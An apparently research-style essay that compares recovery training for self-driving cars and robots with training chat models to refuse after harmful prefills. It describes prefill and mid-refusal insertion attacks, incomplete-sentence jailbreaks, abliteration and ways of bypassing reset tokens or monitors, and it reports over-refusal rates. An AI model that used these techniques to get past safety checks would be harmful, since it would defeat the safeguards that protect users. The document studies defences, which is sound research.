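Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, describe a more active contest. They identified some attention heads, the small units that carry out attention, that support refusal and others that support continuation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut an attack's success rate on one test set from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. They generated only 32 tokens per reply, too few to catch a late refusal. Kwon found that removing any single head from Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusals intact. Both results can be true, because amplifying one part of a model may matter even when other parts can compensate for its removal.

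The model also has information about whether the reply is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) couldn't read this reliably from the latest token of the reply. But when they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a simple classifier separated harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy. The marker also made refusals more frequent. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens without the marker, but over 95% of the time with it, even when the opening was 500 tokens long.

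ChauffeurNet's plain clone had a similar problem. Its overhead drawing showed exactly where the displaced car was, but the clone never steered back. In both cases the policy had the information but hadn't learned to act on it, so better perception alone would probably not have helped. Kwon's main experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with some checks at 7 and 14 billion, and much larger models may work differently.

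### An attacker chooses the deviation

A car drifts mostly because of its policy's own errors, which engineers can measure. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) applies this idea to robots by estimating how far the policy's states differ from the expert's and adding matching noise to the recorded data, so that the recovery examples cover the states the policy is likely to reach.

This lesson applies much less to refusal. An attacker can choose a state because training missed it. The model's own errors are little help in finding such states, because a model that nearly always refuses seldom writes the opening of a harmful response by itself. Physics also limits how far a car can move between decisions, whereas an attacker can supply hundreds of tokens at once.

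Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took a Gemma 2 model that had been given Qi and colleagues' recovery training and began its responses with 500 tokens of harmful text. The model then refused between 47% and 61% of the time across four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. The training clearly generalised to long openings, but an attacker who can choose the length would still succeed about half the time. The test counted only refusals within the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed later ones.

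### A reply can simply stop

A car that has drifted off course still needs a way back after it brakes, but software can end a harmful reply and show a standard refusal. This makes it less important for the policy itself to be able to recover from every state. In the bound described earlier, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. If something reliably ends the reply soon after the first error, u stays small.

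Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models to produce a special reset token. When a model produces it, the software discards everything written so far and keeps only the new reply. For Llama-3-8B, this cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 85.0% to 2.6%.

Many services, however, *stream* replies, showing each word as the model produces it, and they cannot take back words a user has already read. Holding the words back delays the reply. On harmful test requests, the reset method added about a second before the first usable token. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes the same choice for separate monitoring systems, because a monitor that needs the complete reply must either let users see harmful text before judging it or delay everything. The paper's streaming monitor performed about as well as full-reply monitors after reading an average of 18% of the tokens.

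Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, try to act earlier by predicting how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are. Their system scored 81.9 on a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, compared with 80.4 for an existing streaming monitor. Being able to stop a reply is a real advantage over driving, but when replies are streamed, harmful text can still reach the user before the reply is stopped.

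### Breaking off is unlikely text

Drivers make small corrections all the time, so steering back towards a lane looks much like normal driving. Bansal and colleagues could therefore use a smooth curve as the recovery label. Text has no comparable gradual correction. People almost never break off mid-sentence to refuse, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) aims to train models to break the coherence they have learned.

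In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) gave models harmful requests that ended in an unfinished sentence. The models tended to complete the sentence before refusing, often producing harmful content in the process. The researchers then trained a Llama model to refuse abruptly. Refusal improved clearly for one kind of sentence opening in the training data but stayed near its starting level for the others. The model became more vulnerable to most kinds it hadn't trained on. It also improved more on complete requests than on the unfinished ones it had trained on. The same training made a Qwen3 model produce harmful text more often.

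Engineers can reasonably hope that a steering correction learned 50 centimetres from the line will also help at 40, because both the car's state and the correct steering change gradually. Kim and colleagues suggest that their language model instead learned to react to distinctive phrases, which gave it little to apply elsewhere. One possible remedy is to make the switch less abrupt, as in *SafeRI* (2026), which trains a model to write a short transition sentence before the safe continuation.

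### The same words can be legitimate

Leaving the road is nearly always wrong, so ChauffeurNet could derive a recovery label from the car's position and its original path. In text, the same half-written passage could belong to a harmful answer, a novel, a quotation in a news report or a translation for a court case, and for some of these the correct label is to continue. Driving has a milder version of this problem when the car has to pass a parked vehicle.

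Kwon ran a small test with 24 sets of requests in which whether the model should help depended on the user's purpose. When the reply began with an agreeable opening, the model no longer refused any of the requests it had classified as harmful in intent. A recovery label therefore has to depend on the purpose of the request, which the words of the partial reply may not reveal.

Training that ignores this will likely cause over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety training can teach models to associate harmless cues with refusal. Kwon also tried adding an internal signal for harm directly to a model under attack. When Kwon added it only within the reply, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it throughout the text, including the request, raised those figures to 58% and 40%.

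Recovery training doesn't have to make a model wrongly refuse more harmless requests. In the Gemma tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, the original model refused 14.0% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the recovery-trained model refused 12.8%. But those tests started from complete requests and an empty reply, so the results don't show whether the model would break off a legitimate crime story halfway through.

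### An attacker can push again

A car that has returned to its path stays there until something disturbs it again. In the bound for the states a policy reaches itself, the policy's error rate determines the number of mistakes. But someone who controls decoding, the process that turns a model's probabilities into text, can determine that number instead by letting the model recover and then inserting more harmful text. Lyu and colleagues found that a harmful passage placed inside a refusal can turn the reply harmful again.

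Suppose a model has a 97% chance of recovering from each deviation, independent of the others. The chance that it recovers from twenty in a row is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A model can therefore do well on a test with one deviation per reply and still often fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

Repeated sampling has a similar effect even without control over individual tokens. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues generated ten replies to each harmful request, the Llama model with the reset token gave at least one unsafe reply to 16% of requests, compared with 66% for the model without it. Their adversarial tests also assumed that attackers could not change the reset token's probability. When they sharply lowered that probability, the model became about twice as unsafe.

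A company that runs its own model can protect the decoding process and check the request separately. As Kwon points out, text placed in the reply cannot affect a monitor that reads only the request, although attacks that alter the request can still fool it. But someone who downloads the weights can leave out the monitor, suppress the reset token and insert new text as often as they like.

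## Choosing which deviations to train on

Bansal and colleagues randomly shifted their simulated car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, and Qi and colleagues began replies with a random number of harmful tokens, from 1 to 100. But a car can go wrong in other ways, such as driving too fast, and drifting on a straight road differs from drifting halfway round a bend. Developers therefore have to choose the kind of deviation, its size and where it happens. For a chat model, the closest equivalents are the wording of the harmful text, its length and where in the reply it begins.

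Roboticists have developed rules for choosing which deviations to train on, though some argue that a well-built policy may not need added deviations. Refusal researchers have fewer rules, but they have measured the effects of training on too narrow a range of examples.

### Injecting the learner's own mistakes

One rule is to inject the mistakes the learner is likely to make anyway. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this while a supervisor, either a person or a program, demonstrates a task with a robot. Software adds random noise to each command before the robot carries it out, and the supervisor has to correct the result. The demonstrations then include small mistakes and recoveries from them. DAgger collects corrections too, but it lets the half-trained robot act, which can put a real machine in dangerous states. People also find it tedious to label the robot's mistakes.

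To decide how much noise to add, Laskey and colleagues split the robot's error on its own states into two parts. One is its error on the supervisor's states, which ordinary training reduces. The other is the gap between the two errors, which comes from covariate shift. If each step's error lies between 0 and 1 and the task has T steps, then

gap ≤ T × √(D / 2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the paths the robot takes and the paths of the noisy supervisor. Without noise, a supervisor who always responds to a state in the same way has no chance of giving any other command. D is then infinite as soon as the robot makes a mistake, and the bound is useless. Gaussian noise gives every command some probability, which makes D finite. To make D small, the team looks for the noise that minimises

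the average, over the robot's paths, of the sum over steps of −log(probability that the noisy supervisor gives the robot's command).

In other words, the noisy supervisor should often do what the robot would do. But the team needs to choose the noise before it has a finished robot whose paths it can measure. DART therefore works in rounds:

1. Collect demonstrations and train a first policy.
2. Compare the policy's commands with the supervisor's, on demonstrations kept out of its training.
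3. Give the noise the same size and direction as the differences.
4. Scale the noise to the total error expected of the final robot.
5. Collect new demonstrations with this noise and retrain on all the data, for as many rounds as planned.

Suppose the learner's average squared error is 0.04 in steering and 0.01 in throttle, and the two errors are unrelated. The fitted noise then has these values as its variances, so the supervisor mostly has to correct steering mistakes. If the team expects three times as much squared error once the robot acts by itself, it raises the variances to 0.12 and 0.03.

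Laskey and colleagues tested DART on simulated walking bodies and a real robot arm, not on cars. In simulation, it matched DAgger on all four bodies, while plain cloning fell short on two. On the most complex body, a humanoid, the noise lowered the supervisor's score by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran scored over 80% below the supervisor. DAgger also took about three times as much computing time. Noise of a fixed size in every direction performed poorly.

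Four people taught the robot arm to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Cloning succeeded 49% of the time. With noise scaled to three times the measured error, success rose to 79%. With six times the error it was 72%, and the researchers suggest that this much noise may have been too much for the demonstrators. Four demonstrators are too few to tell whether the difference between 79% and 72% is real, but the gain over cloning is large.

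The paper also derives a version for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, as a chat model does with tokens. In this version, the noise is the rate at which a random action replaces the supervisor's choice, set to match how often the learner would disagree with the supervisor. Applying this to refusal is an inference, and the result is discouraging. Since a chat model seldom starts a harmful answer by itself, the rule would inject almost no harmful openings. Random tokens would also produce gibberish more often than harmful text.

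### What noise can achieve in continuous control

Eight years later, a theoretical analysis reached a simpler rule. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study policies with continuous actions, such as steering angles. They describe errors as compounding exponentially when

error over a whole run ≥ C^T × error on the expert's states,

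up to a constant factor, for some number C above 1. If C is 1.1 and the run lasts 100 steps, the multiplier is already about 13,800.

They build on the result by Simchowitz and colleagues that cloning can suffer this kind of growth. In some systems that are unstable without active control, no learning method can avoid it in the worst case using only data from undisturbed expert runs, so the data has to change.

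Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues propose a small change to how the data is collected. The expert acts as usual, and software adds noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, to the commands. The expert's intended command, without the noise, is recorded as the label. Some runs have no noise at all. They prove that training on this mixture avoids exponential compounding of errors, provided that the system and the policies respond smoothly and the expert can recover from limited disturbances. The method doesn't require measuring the learner's errors or collecting data in rounds.

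Noise that is equal in all directions is enough because the system reshapes it. Suppose a small steering error soon produces a large sideways drift but hardly affects the car's speed. Steering noise has the same effect, so the noisy runs vary a lot in sideways position and little in speed. They therefore contain the most corrections in the directions where the learner's mistakes would grow most. Near the expert's path, the spread of the states is roughly σ²W, where σ is the size of the noise and W is the *controllability Gramian*, a matrix that adds up the effects of earlier noise that remain after the expert's corrections.

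Runs without noise also matter. A car doesn't respond to steering in exact proportion, so noisy runs drift away from clean ones even when the noise averages to zero. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues construct pairs of experts that a learner could tell apart from a single clean run but probably not from noisy ones. A learner trained only on the noisy runs is left with an error that grows with the fourth power of σ, so doubling the noise multiplies this part of the error by 16. Adding clean runs lets a team use enough noise to teach recovery without accepting this error.

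Their experiments partly contradict the earlier ones. On a simulated running body, fixed noise did about as well as the methods that collect data in rounds. On a humanoid, DAgger and DART could do worse than fixed noise. But Laskey and colleagues had set their fixed noise to a variance of 1 for every body without tuning it, so they may have picked a bad level. Both papers found that plain expert data is often insufficient and that small disturbances can fix this. They differ on whether those disturbances need to be fitted to the learner.

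The theory assumes that a small perturbation causes only a small change in the state and in the right response, which isn't guaranteed for text. One changed word can turn a warning into an instruction, and two harmful openings with the same meaning can share hardly any tokens. Generation also doesn't spread a few random token changes across the openings an attacker would choose. Qi and colleagues' training does something similar to the practical advice to mix perturbed and unperturbed examples, but the proof doesn't extend to it.

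### A policy that steers back without extra data

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) changes the policy's loss and leaves the training data alone. A simple illustration is a car at a distance x to the left or right of its line, with a policy that sets its sideways speed. In every demonstration, the car is exactly on the line and its sideways speed is zero. Ordinary cloning teaches the policy what to do at x = 0 but does not determine how its output changes as x moves away from 0.

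Whether the car recovers depends on the slope of its sideways speed with respect to x, its offset from the demonstrated path. If the sideways speed is −0.5x, the offset shrinks to 37% of its starting value in two seconds, whereas at +0.5x it grows to 2.7 times its starting value in the same time. Both policies match the demonstrations perfectly because both give zero sideways speed when x is zero. Training can favour the first policy by penalising a positive slope at the recorded states, without any examples of a displaced car.

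With more than one quantity to track, a matrix A takes the place of the slope. It describes how a small difference from a demonstrated state grows or shrinks, and the difference dies away if all of A's eigenvalues have negative real parts. The loss is

sum over examples of [squared error in the action + λ × sum over eigenvalues of max(0, real part)],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing A requires a model of both the robot and its surroundings. When the surroundings follow unknown rules, as another driver does, Mehta and colleagues penalise instability in the robot's own state and also how strongly the policy reacts to the surroundings. The second penalty has an obvious danger, because a car that ignored the other driver would be very stable. The imitation loss has to keep it attentive.

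Mehta and colleagues compared their method, Stable-BC, with behavior cloning and CCIL in a simulation where an autonomous car crossed an intersection while avoiding a human driver. CCIL learns a model of the system and uses it to generate extra training examples. The researchers tested ordinary conditions, a human driver who ignored the autonomous car, and starting positions outside the training data. Stable-BC outperformed both alternatives in all three tests, and adding CCIL's examples to it made a negligible difference. They conclude that data augmentation "may not be necessary" with Stable-BC.

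In a simulated drone task, Stable-BC also reached its best performance with fewer demonstrations than DART. Ten people then taught a robot arm to play air hockey, and Stable-BC hit the puck more often than behavior cloning after 15, 60 or 120 seconds of demonstrations. With 1,200 seconds, the two did about equally well, so Stable-BC seems to help mostly when there is little data.

This method can replace choosing deviations only if the engineers know how the robot moves, and it keeps the policy stable only close to the demonstrated states. In the intersection test, each car's state was just two numbers. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues offer another method that leaves the data unchanged, for systems that settle down by themselves. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before observing the state again, which can prevent errors from compounding exponentially. Neither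 method removes the need for varied data in an unstable system that nobody can model well.

Tokens are discrete, so there is no slope between them to penalise. A model's internal activity is continuous, though, and Lyu and colleagues mention defences that disturb it during training, some of which also help against attacks written in ordinary text. Even so, pulling a model towards familiar data would be an odd way to stop a harmful reply, because a base model has learned that a half-written answer usually continues. Chat models still need examples that show where to break off, so it matters which cases those examples cover.

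### Depth

Recovery training on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens protected a Gemma 2 model only about half the time when its answer began with 500 harmful tokens. Well-trained models rarely write harmful texts that long, so Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took them from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply, whose answers averaged over 3,500 tokens. They argue that training on longer openings only moves the point of failure and leads to an arms race in which attacks and training examples both keep getting longer.

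Protection can weaken well before 500 tokens. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens. Attacks then succeeded 3.8% of the time with 25 tokens, 9.0% with 50, 13.2% with 75 and 20.9% with 100. Because the success rate rises gradually past the training length, a test just beyond that length would make the training look better than a much deeper test would.

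Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose checking the reply again as the model writes it, without changing the model. In one version, the software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the reply so far. It adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn to the copy, then lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply. The added marker makes the model respond almost as if its turn were just beginning, which is where refusal training works best.

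The second version reads the model's internal activity at the inserted marker without generating extra text. A linear classifier checks that activity and stops the reply if it detects harm. The researchers trained the classifier on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens up to a depth of 500.

The classifier version stopped nearly 100% of harmful replies at every tested depth, up to 2,500 tokens, across several families of open models. It also cut the success rate of several kinds of adversarial prompt from over 50% to under 3% and added few false alarms on harmless tasks. The version that writes a short continuation refused over 95% of the time on most models with good safety training. It did worse on a reasoning model from DeepSeek, although the classifier still worked there. For comparison, asking Gemma 2 whether its previous answer was harmful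 produced refusals 95% to 99% of the time after 500 tokens, but raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 14.0% to 20.6%.

The classifier worked at five times the greatest depth it was trained on, while recovery training worked only about half the time at five times the greatest depth it was trained on. This comparison isn't controlled, but the difference may be because the classifier only has to recognise harm, and longer harmful text gives it more evidence. A policy also has to produce a refusal that fits badly with everything before it.

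For a company that runs its own model, re-checking therefore looks like a better way to handle deviations deep into a reply than training on ever longer examples. However, streamed replies can still show harmful text between checks, and anyone running an open model can leave the checks out.

### Position

All the prefill tests so far put the harmful text first. Lyu and colleagues instead cut off a refusal at a random point, added the opening of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Prefill is the special case in which the cut comes before the first word of the refusal. Without further training, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma 2 model failed this test more than 75% of the time. As few as ten harmful tokens could be enough to make a model fail, even after a long stretch of refusal.

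To train against this, the researchers let the current model determine which examples it sees. For each harmful request they have a refusal r and a harmful answer. They cut r at 32 random positions and add the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer each time, which gives 32 candidate states. They score each state s as

Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s).

H(s) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next part of the harmful answer. R(s) is the same average for a short new refusal, taking whichever of four stock phrases the model finds most likely. A high Φ means that the model strongly prefers to continue the harmful answer. Training then solves

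minimise over θ the average of −log p_θ(r | s*), where s* is the candidate with the largest Φ_θ(s).

Here θ is the model's parameters and p_θ(r | s*) is the probability the model gives to the refusal from the chosen state. Suppose one candidate has H = −0.5 and R = −3.0, and another H = −1.0 and R = −1.2. Their scores are 2.5 and 0.2, so the model trains on the first. After an update, the search runs again on the updated model and may pick a different position. This is a *min-max* scheme, in which one step looks for the worst case and the other reduces the damage. Unlike in standard adversarial training, the two steps use different measures. A second loss on harmless requests, with equal weight, is meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

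Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat further. The ranges below run from harmful spans of 25 tokens to spans of 100.

| Further training | Attack success, span inside a refusal | Attack success, span at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
| Refusals after a 50-token prefill | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Refusals after the worst of 32 insertions | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |

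Training on prefills also helped considerably against insertions, so the model had learned something more general than how to handle a bad start. But a 25-token span inserted inside a refusal still succeeded almost five times as often as one at the start. Training on worst-case insertions closed most of that gap. The results were similar on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, except that on Gemma 2 this training protected less well against prefills than prefill training did, with attack success rates of 13.8% to 29.2% compared with 7.1% to 22.6%. A likely reason is that random cuts rarely fall at the very start of the refusal.

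The test changes depth as well as position. If a 25-token span follows 100 tokens of refusal, the reply is already 125 tokens deep, well past the 50 tokens of the prefill training, so some of the failures may come from depth. The researchers also didn't train a model on random insertions without the search, so the table can't show how much the search adds beyond varying the position.

The scoring is also crude, because an attack counts as successful if the next 50 tokens contain no common refusal phrase, whether or not they contain anything harmful. The paper gives no scores for usefulness or over-refusal, so we don't know whether the improvement made either worse. Still, the difference between roughly 18–34% and 3–6% is large enough that changing the examples clearly mattered.

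### Wording

Harmful openings of the same length and position can still differ in wording. Kim and colleagues studied nine kinds of unfinished sentence, grouped by what they lead the model to write next, such as a method, a numbered step, an example or a quotation from a source. They placed these at the end of the user's request, not in the reply, so their results apply to prefill only by analogy. Unfinished sentences that led into a method or a numbered step were among the most effective. Hypothetical and corrective unfinished sentences worked less well than a complete harmful question.

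Their abrupt-refusal training for Llama 3.1, which carried over poorly, used 1,000 unfinished requests with three kinds of ending: a bare comma, a phrase introducing an example and a phrase introducing a method. Results clearly improved only for the method phrase. Among the kinds missing from the training data, only openings with numbered steps improved.

This fits Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the model reacts to distinctive phrases, since phrases that introduce an example are common in harmless text. If that suggestion is right, a team could train on every common phrase and still not teach the model to recognise a harmful continuation. Training also has to show the model that the phrase alone doesn't determine whether to refuse, for example by pairing the same phrase with a refusal in one request and a helpful answer in another. This remedy is an inference that the study didn't test.

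The same training made Qwen3-4B more harmful. This model tends to reinterpret a harmful request safely where other models refuse outright. The training examples forced it into a different style, and its refusals came sooner but the quality of its text fell. A set of deviations that suits one model may therefore need different recovery labels for another.

The results also depend on how the software formats the conversation. With Llama 3.1, unfinished requests succeeded 57.9% of the time as plain text but 18.2% with the usual markers between turns. With Qwen3-4B, the markers raised success from 32.6% to 65.5%. The training examples used a plain instruction format, so transfer might not be as poor, or might be worse, in an ordinary chat service. The judge also counted some mild cases as successes, because any harm score above zero qualified.

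Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *INSEP*. Their method mainly defends against *abliteration*, an attack that edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, but one part of the loss trains the model to refuse after its reply has opened with agreement. At every training step, each harmful request in the batch gets a random opener from a pool of 86. The openers range from formal to terse and include numbered lists, headings and code blocks. The test used different openers, in two layouts.

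On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had an average harm score of 0.022 under this prefill attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method without opener training scored 0.062, and the original model scored 0.101. The training did carry over to unseen openers, but the original model was already fairly safe on this test, which left little room for improvement. The openers were also short, so the result doesn't show whether the training helps when a reply is already hundreds of tokens long.

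Training with 86 openers succeeded in one study and training with three failed in the other, but the number of openers may not explain the difference. The studies also differ in many other ways, including the models, the scoring and where the opening appears. A fair test would train the same model on different numbers of openers and keep everything else fixed.

The *INSEP* comparison also covers training on deviations that have little to do with wording. Two older defences, ReFAT and ART, train a model to refuse even after someone has removed the internal signal most closely linked to refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT raised the harm score under prefill from 0.101 to 0.528, and ART raised it to 0.302. Brugere and colleagues ran both at their published default settings, and better settings might have done less damage. But practice at recovering from one kind of deviation doesn't necessarily help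 a model recover from another, and can make it worse at doing so.

### Drawing a grid of deviations

A grid can show what a training set leaves out. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse after 1 to 100 harmful tokens at the start of the reply, using openers from one pool. The team then runs one test that resembles the training data and three that change the openers, the position and the depth, one at a time. With two levels for each factor, the grid has eight cells.

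| Depth of the reply | Where the harmful text begins | Openers from the training pool | New openers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens | Start of the reply | Trained and tested | Tested only |
| Up to 100 tokens | Inside a refusal | Tested only | Neither |
| Over 100 tokens | Start of the reply | Tested only | Neither |
| Over 100 tokens | Inside a refusal | Neither | Neither |

The training set covers one of the four cells tested. If the model fails in one of the other three, the team knows which change caused the failure. Published tests often can't isolate the cause this way. Lyu and colleagues changed position and depth together, and the 500-token test by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used harmful text from a different source than the training text, so the wording may have differed too.

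Suppose the attacks succeed 3% of the time in the trained cell, 10% with new openers, 20% inside a refusal and 45% at greater depth. The average is 19.5%, but an attacker who can choose will attack at greater depth and succeed 45% of the time, so the team should worry most about its weakest cell. The four untested cells, which combine two or more changes, may be worse still. An average makes more sense for a car that drifts by accident, if it weights each cell by how often the car ends up there.

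Filling every cell by hand soon becomes impractical. Five levels on each of the three axes make 125 cells, so Qi and colleagues' 256 harmful requests would give about two per cell. Random sampling covers more combinations with the same data. Qi and colleagues sampled a new depth each time they used a harmful reply, and Brugere and colleagues sampled a new opener. The two methods would be easy to combine, and position could be randomized too.

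Searching for the worst case, as Lyu and colleagues do, focuses training where the model is weakest, but it can only find weaknesses among the candidates it is given. Their search tries 32 positions with a harmful span of 50 tokens, so it cannot reveal failures that occur after 500 tokens or after an opener missing from the data.

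## Writing the recovery the model should learn

Developers need a recovery label for each deviated state they train on, and recordings of good behaviour don't contain these labels. For cars, engineers have taken them from geometry, other recorded drives and planning software. Labels from each source have sometimes taught the car the wrong thing.

### Steering computed from geometry

ALVINN's software turned each camera image into 14 extra ones, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off its heading. It used a short calculation to label each extra image with the correct steering. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was steering towards a point a fixed distance ahead, so the label was the steering that would take the van from its new position to that same point.

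Suppose the road is straight and the software has shifted the van sideways by d metres. An arc that reaches a point L metres ahead then has the radius

r = (L² + d²) / (2d).

With a shift of 1 metre, the radius is about 200 metres at L = 20, which is a gentle curve, and 13 metres at L = 5, which is about as tight as a turn into a side street. So the label depends heavily on L, which the engineer picks and no driver demonstrated.

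The calculation also starts from the driver's steering at that moment. Pomerleau notes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that drivers occasionally steer wrongly for a moment, and all 15 examples made from that image share the mistake. The network can't fit such examples well, so they would accumulate in the store of 200 if the software discarded only examples the network had already learned. For every 15 new examples, the software therefore replaced the ten with the lowest error and another five chosen at random.

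NVIDIA's DAVE-2 labeled each shifted or rotated image with the steering that would bring the car back to the right position and heading in two seconds. Bojarski and colleagues chose the sizes of the shifts and rotations at random, with a spread twice as wide as they had measured in human drivers. The car then steered itself for about 98% of a typical local trip, not counting lane changes and turns.

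*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on a wheeled robot from before the group had a car. The robot drifted off a bicycle path after a few tens of metres. The group suspected that its network had learned to recover from being off to one side but not from pointing the wrong way. After they added rotated images with matching steering corrections to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

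### The driver's own path as the wrong target

PilotNet, which grew out of DAVE-2, predicts a path for the car instead of a steering angle. At first, the label was the path the human driver had taken, so every shifted image taught the network to return to that path. By mid-2019, new versions were scoring better and better in the team's simulator but becoming less stable on the road.

A clue was that networks trained only to stay in lane perfectly followed lane changes that had been included in the simulator's recordings by accident. The simulator and the training data both produced shifted views by warping real footage as if the world were flat, which distorts poles and trees and leaves subtler traces that people can't see. These traces reveal how far the software has moved the view from the driver's path. When the label is the driver's path, the network can predict it from the traces alone,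 without using the road, but real driving leaves no such traces.

The team changed the label to the centre of the lane, marked by hand. Suppose the driver was 20 centimetres left of centre and the software shifts the view 50 centimetres to the right. The old label is to move 50 centimetres left, which the network can infer from the distortion alone. The new label is to move 30 centimetres left, which the network can work out only by finding the lane. Drivers typically wandered by about 20 centimetres, which was enough to stop the network from inferring the label from traces of the distortion.

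To measure the effect, the team drove the same highway once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, then calculated how much of the driver's bias each network copied in the simulator. Networks trained on human paths often copied more than 50% of the bias, while those trained on lane centres copied less than 5% and drove very well on the road.

A chat model could learn a similar shortcut, although this is an inference from the driving case. If all the harmful openings in its training came from one other model, it might learn to break off whenever the text stops sounding like its own. Developers could guard against this by also training it on harmless openings from that other model, with labels that continue them, so that it could not tell from the source alone whether to break off.

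### A retrieved human path or a planner's path

Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, compared two kinds of label on a much larger scale. They started from about 100,000 real driving scenes and made deviated versions as follows:

1. Rebuild the scene in three dimensions from its recordings, so that software can render what the cameras would see from a new position. Drop the scenes that render badly.
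2. Choose a path that the driver didn't take from 16,384 typical human ones. It may end up to 20 metres ahead of or behind the real path's end, up to 2 metres to the side and up to 20 degrees off its heading.
3. Spread the end points over a grid, 5 metres apart lengthwise and half a metre apart sideways. Throw out paths that cause a crash, leave the road or score below 0.8 on a standard driving measure.
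4. Simulate the car along the chosen path while the other vehicles react to it. The place where it ends up is the deviated state.
5. Produce a label for the next few seconds and simulate that too. Keep it only if it scores perfectly on every part of the driving measure except progress, where half marks are enough.

The first kind of label is a path recorded from a human driver. The software searches 103,288 recorded paths for one that fits the car's current motion and ends where the original driver ended up. It describes each path by six numbers (two for initial speed, one for initial heading, two for final position and one for final heading) and picks the path with the smallest total difference from the target values.

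The second kind comes from a *privileged planner*, a rule-based program that reads the exact position of everything in the simulated scene. It looks for the best way forward from the deviated state, whether or not that rejoins the original drive. Its driving is sometimes less humanlike. It can also react to something the cameras can't see, and then the network can't learn the reason for the label.

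After five rounds of sampling for each kind of path, the team had 147,000 scenes with retrieved paths and 237,000 with planner paths. There were fewer scenes with retrieved paths because those paths passed the filter less often. The team then trained several driving models on a mix of simulated and real scenes. The table gives their scores on navhard, a test of difficult situations. The score combines penalties for faults such as collisions with an average of measures such as progress and comfort, and higher is better.

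| Driving model | Real scenes only | With retrieved human paths | With planner paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, predicts one path | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive, can generate different paths | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, scores a list of paths (smaller) | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GTRS-Dense (larger) | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

Both kinds of label helped every model. The final scores aren't a clean comparison because there were more planner scenes, but Tian and colleagues also tracked the scores as they added data. With retrieved paths, the gains levelled off earlier and at a lower score. The planner keeps producing different solutions, but every retrieved path leads back to the same recorded drive, so a fifth deviated version of a scene adds little that the first four didn't. Each rendered scene still brings more visual flaws, which can eventually lower the score.

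Retrieved paths had an advantage only when there was little simulated data, and the advantage was clearest for the larger GTRS-Dense model. The team thinks this is probably because retrieved paths resemble the human driving in the rest of the training set, which makes them easier to learn.

Varied labels hurt LTF. Its score with planner paths peaked at about one simulated scene for every real one, then fell as more were added. DiffusionDrive, which is about the same size, kept improving almost linearly. LTF can give only one path for each situation. Suppose the planner passes a stopped van a metre to the left in one scene and a metre to the right in another that looks nearly the same. The path that minimizes squared error is the average of the two, which runs straight into the van.

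GTRS-Dense did not need path labels for the simulated scenes. Trained there only to predict each candidate path's score, it reached 46.9 in the smaller version and 48.0 in the larger, slightly better than with planner paths. But in training without simulation, removing the human paths from the real scenes lowered the scores to 37.6 and 38.8. A good scoring rule can apparently replace the path label for a deviated state if the model still has good examples to copy elsewhere.

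PilotNet's history is a reason to be careful with these results. Most navhard scenes use the same kind of rendering as the training scenes, and the test scores driving with essentially the same measure that was used to filter the labels. On navtest, which uses only real footage, the gains were smaller, at most 2.9 points, but planner paths still matched or beat retrieved ones for every model.

A language model is more like DiffusionDrive than LTF, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token and can keep two good answers separate. This comparison is only an inference, but if it holds, developers can train a chat model on several kinds of recovery without the model blending them into something useless.

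### Refusing or helping partway through a reply

An abrupt, fixed refusal is the easiest label to produce. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples come close to this, because they used the same refusal for a given request wherever they cut off the harmful reply. Training on these examples protected well against prefill attacks and made the model slightly less useful. A fixed refusal works after any harmful opening, but it leaves the harmful text in the reply. The abrupt style also may not suit the model being trained. Abrupt refusals made Kim and colleagues' Qwen3 model more harmful.

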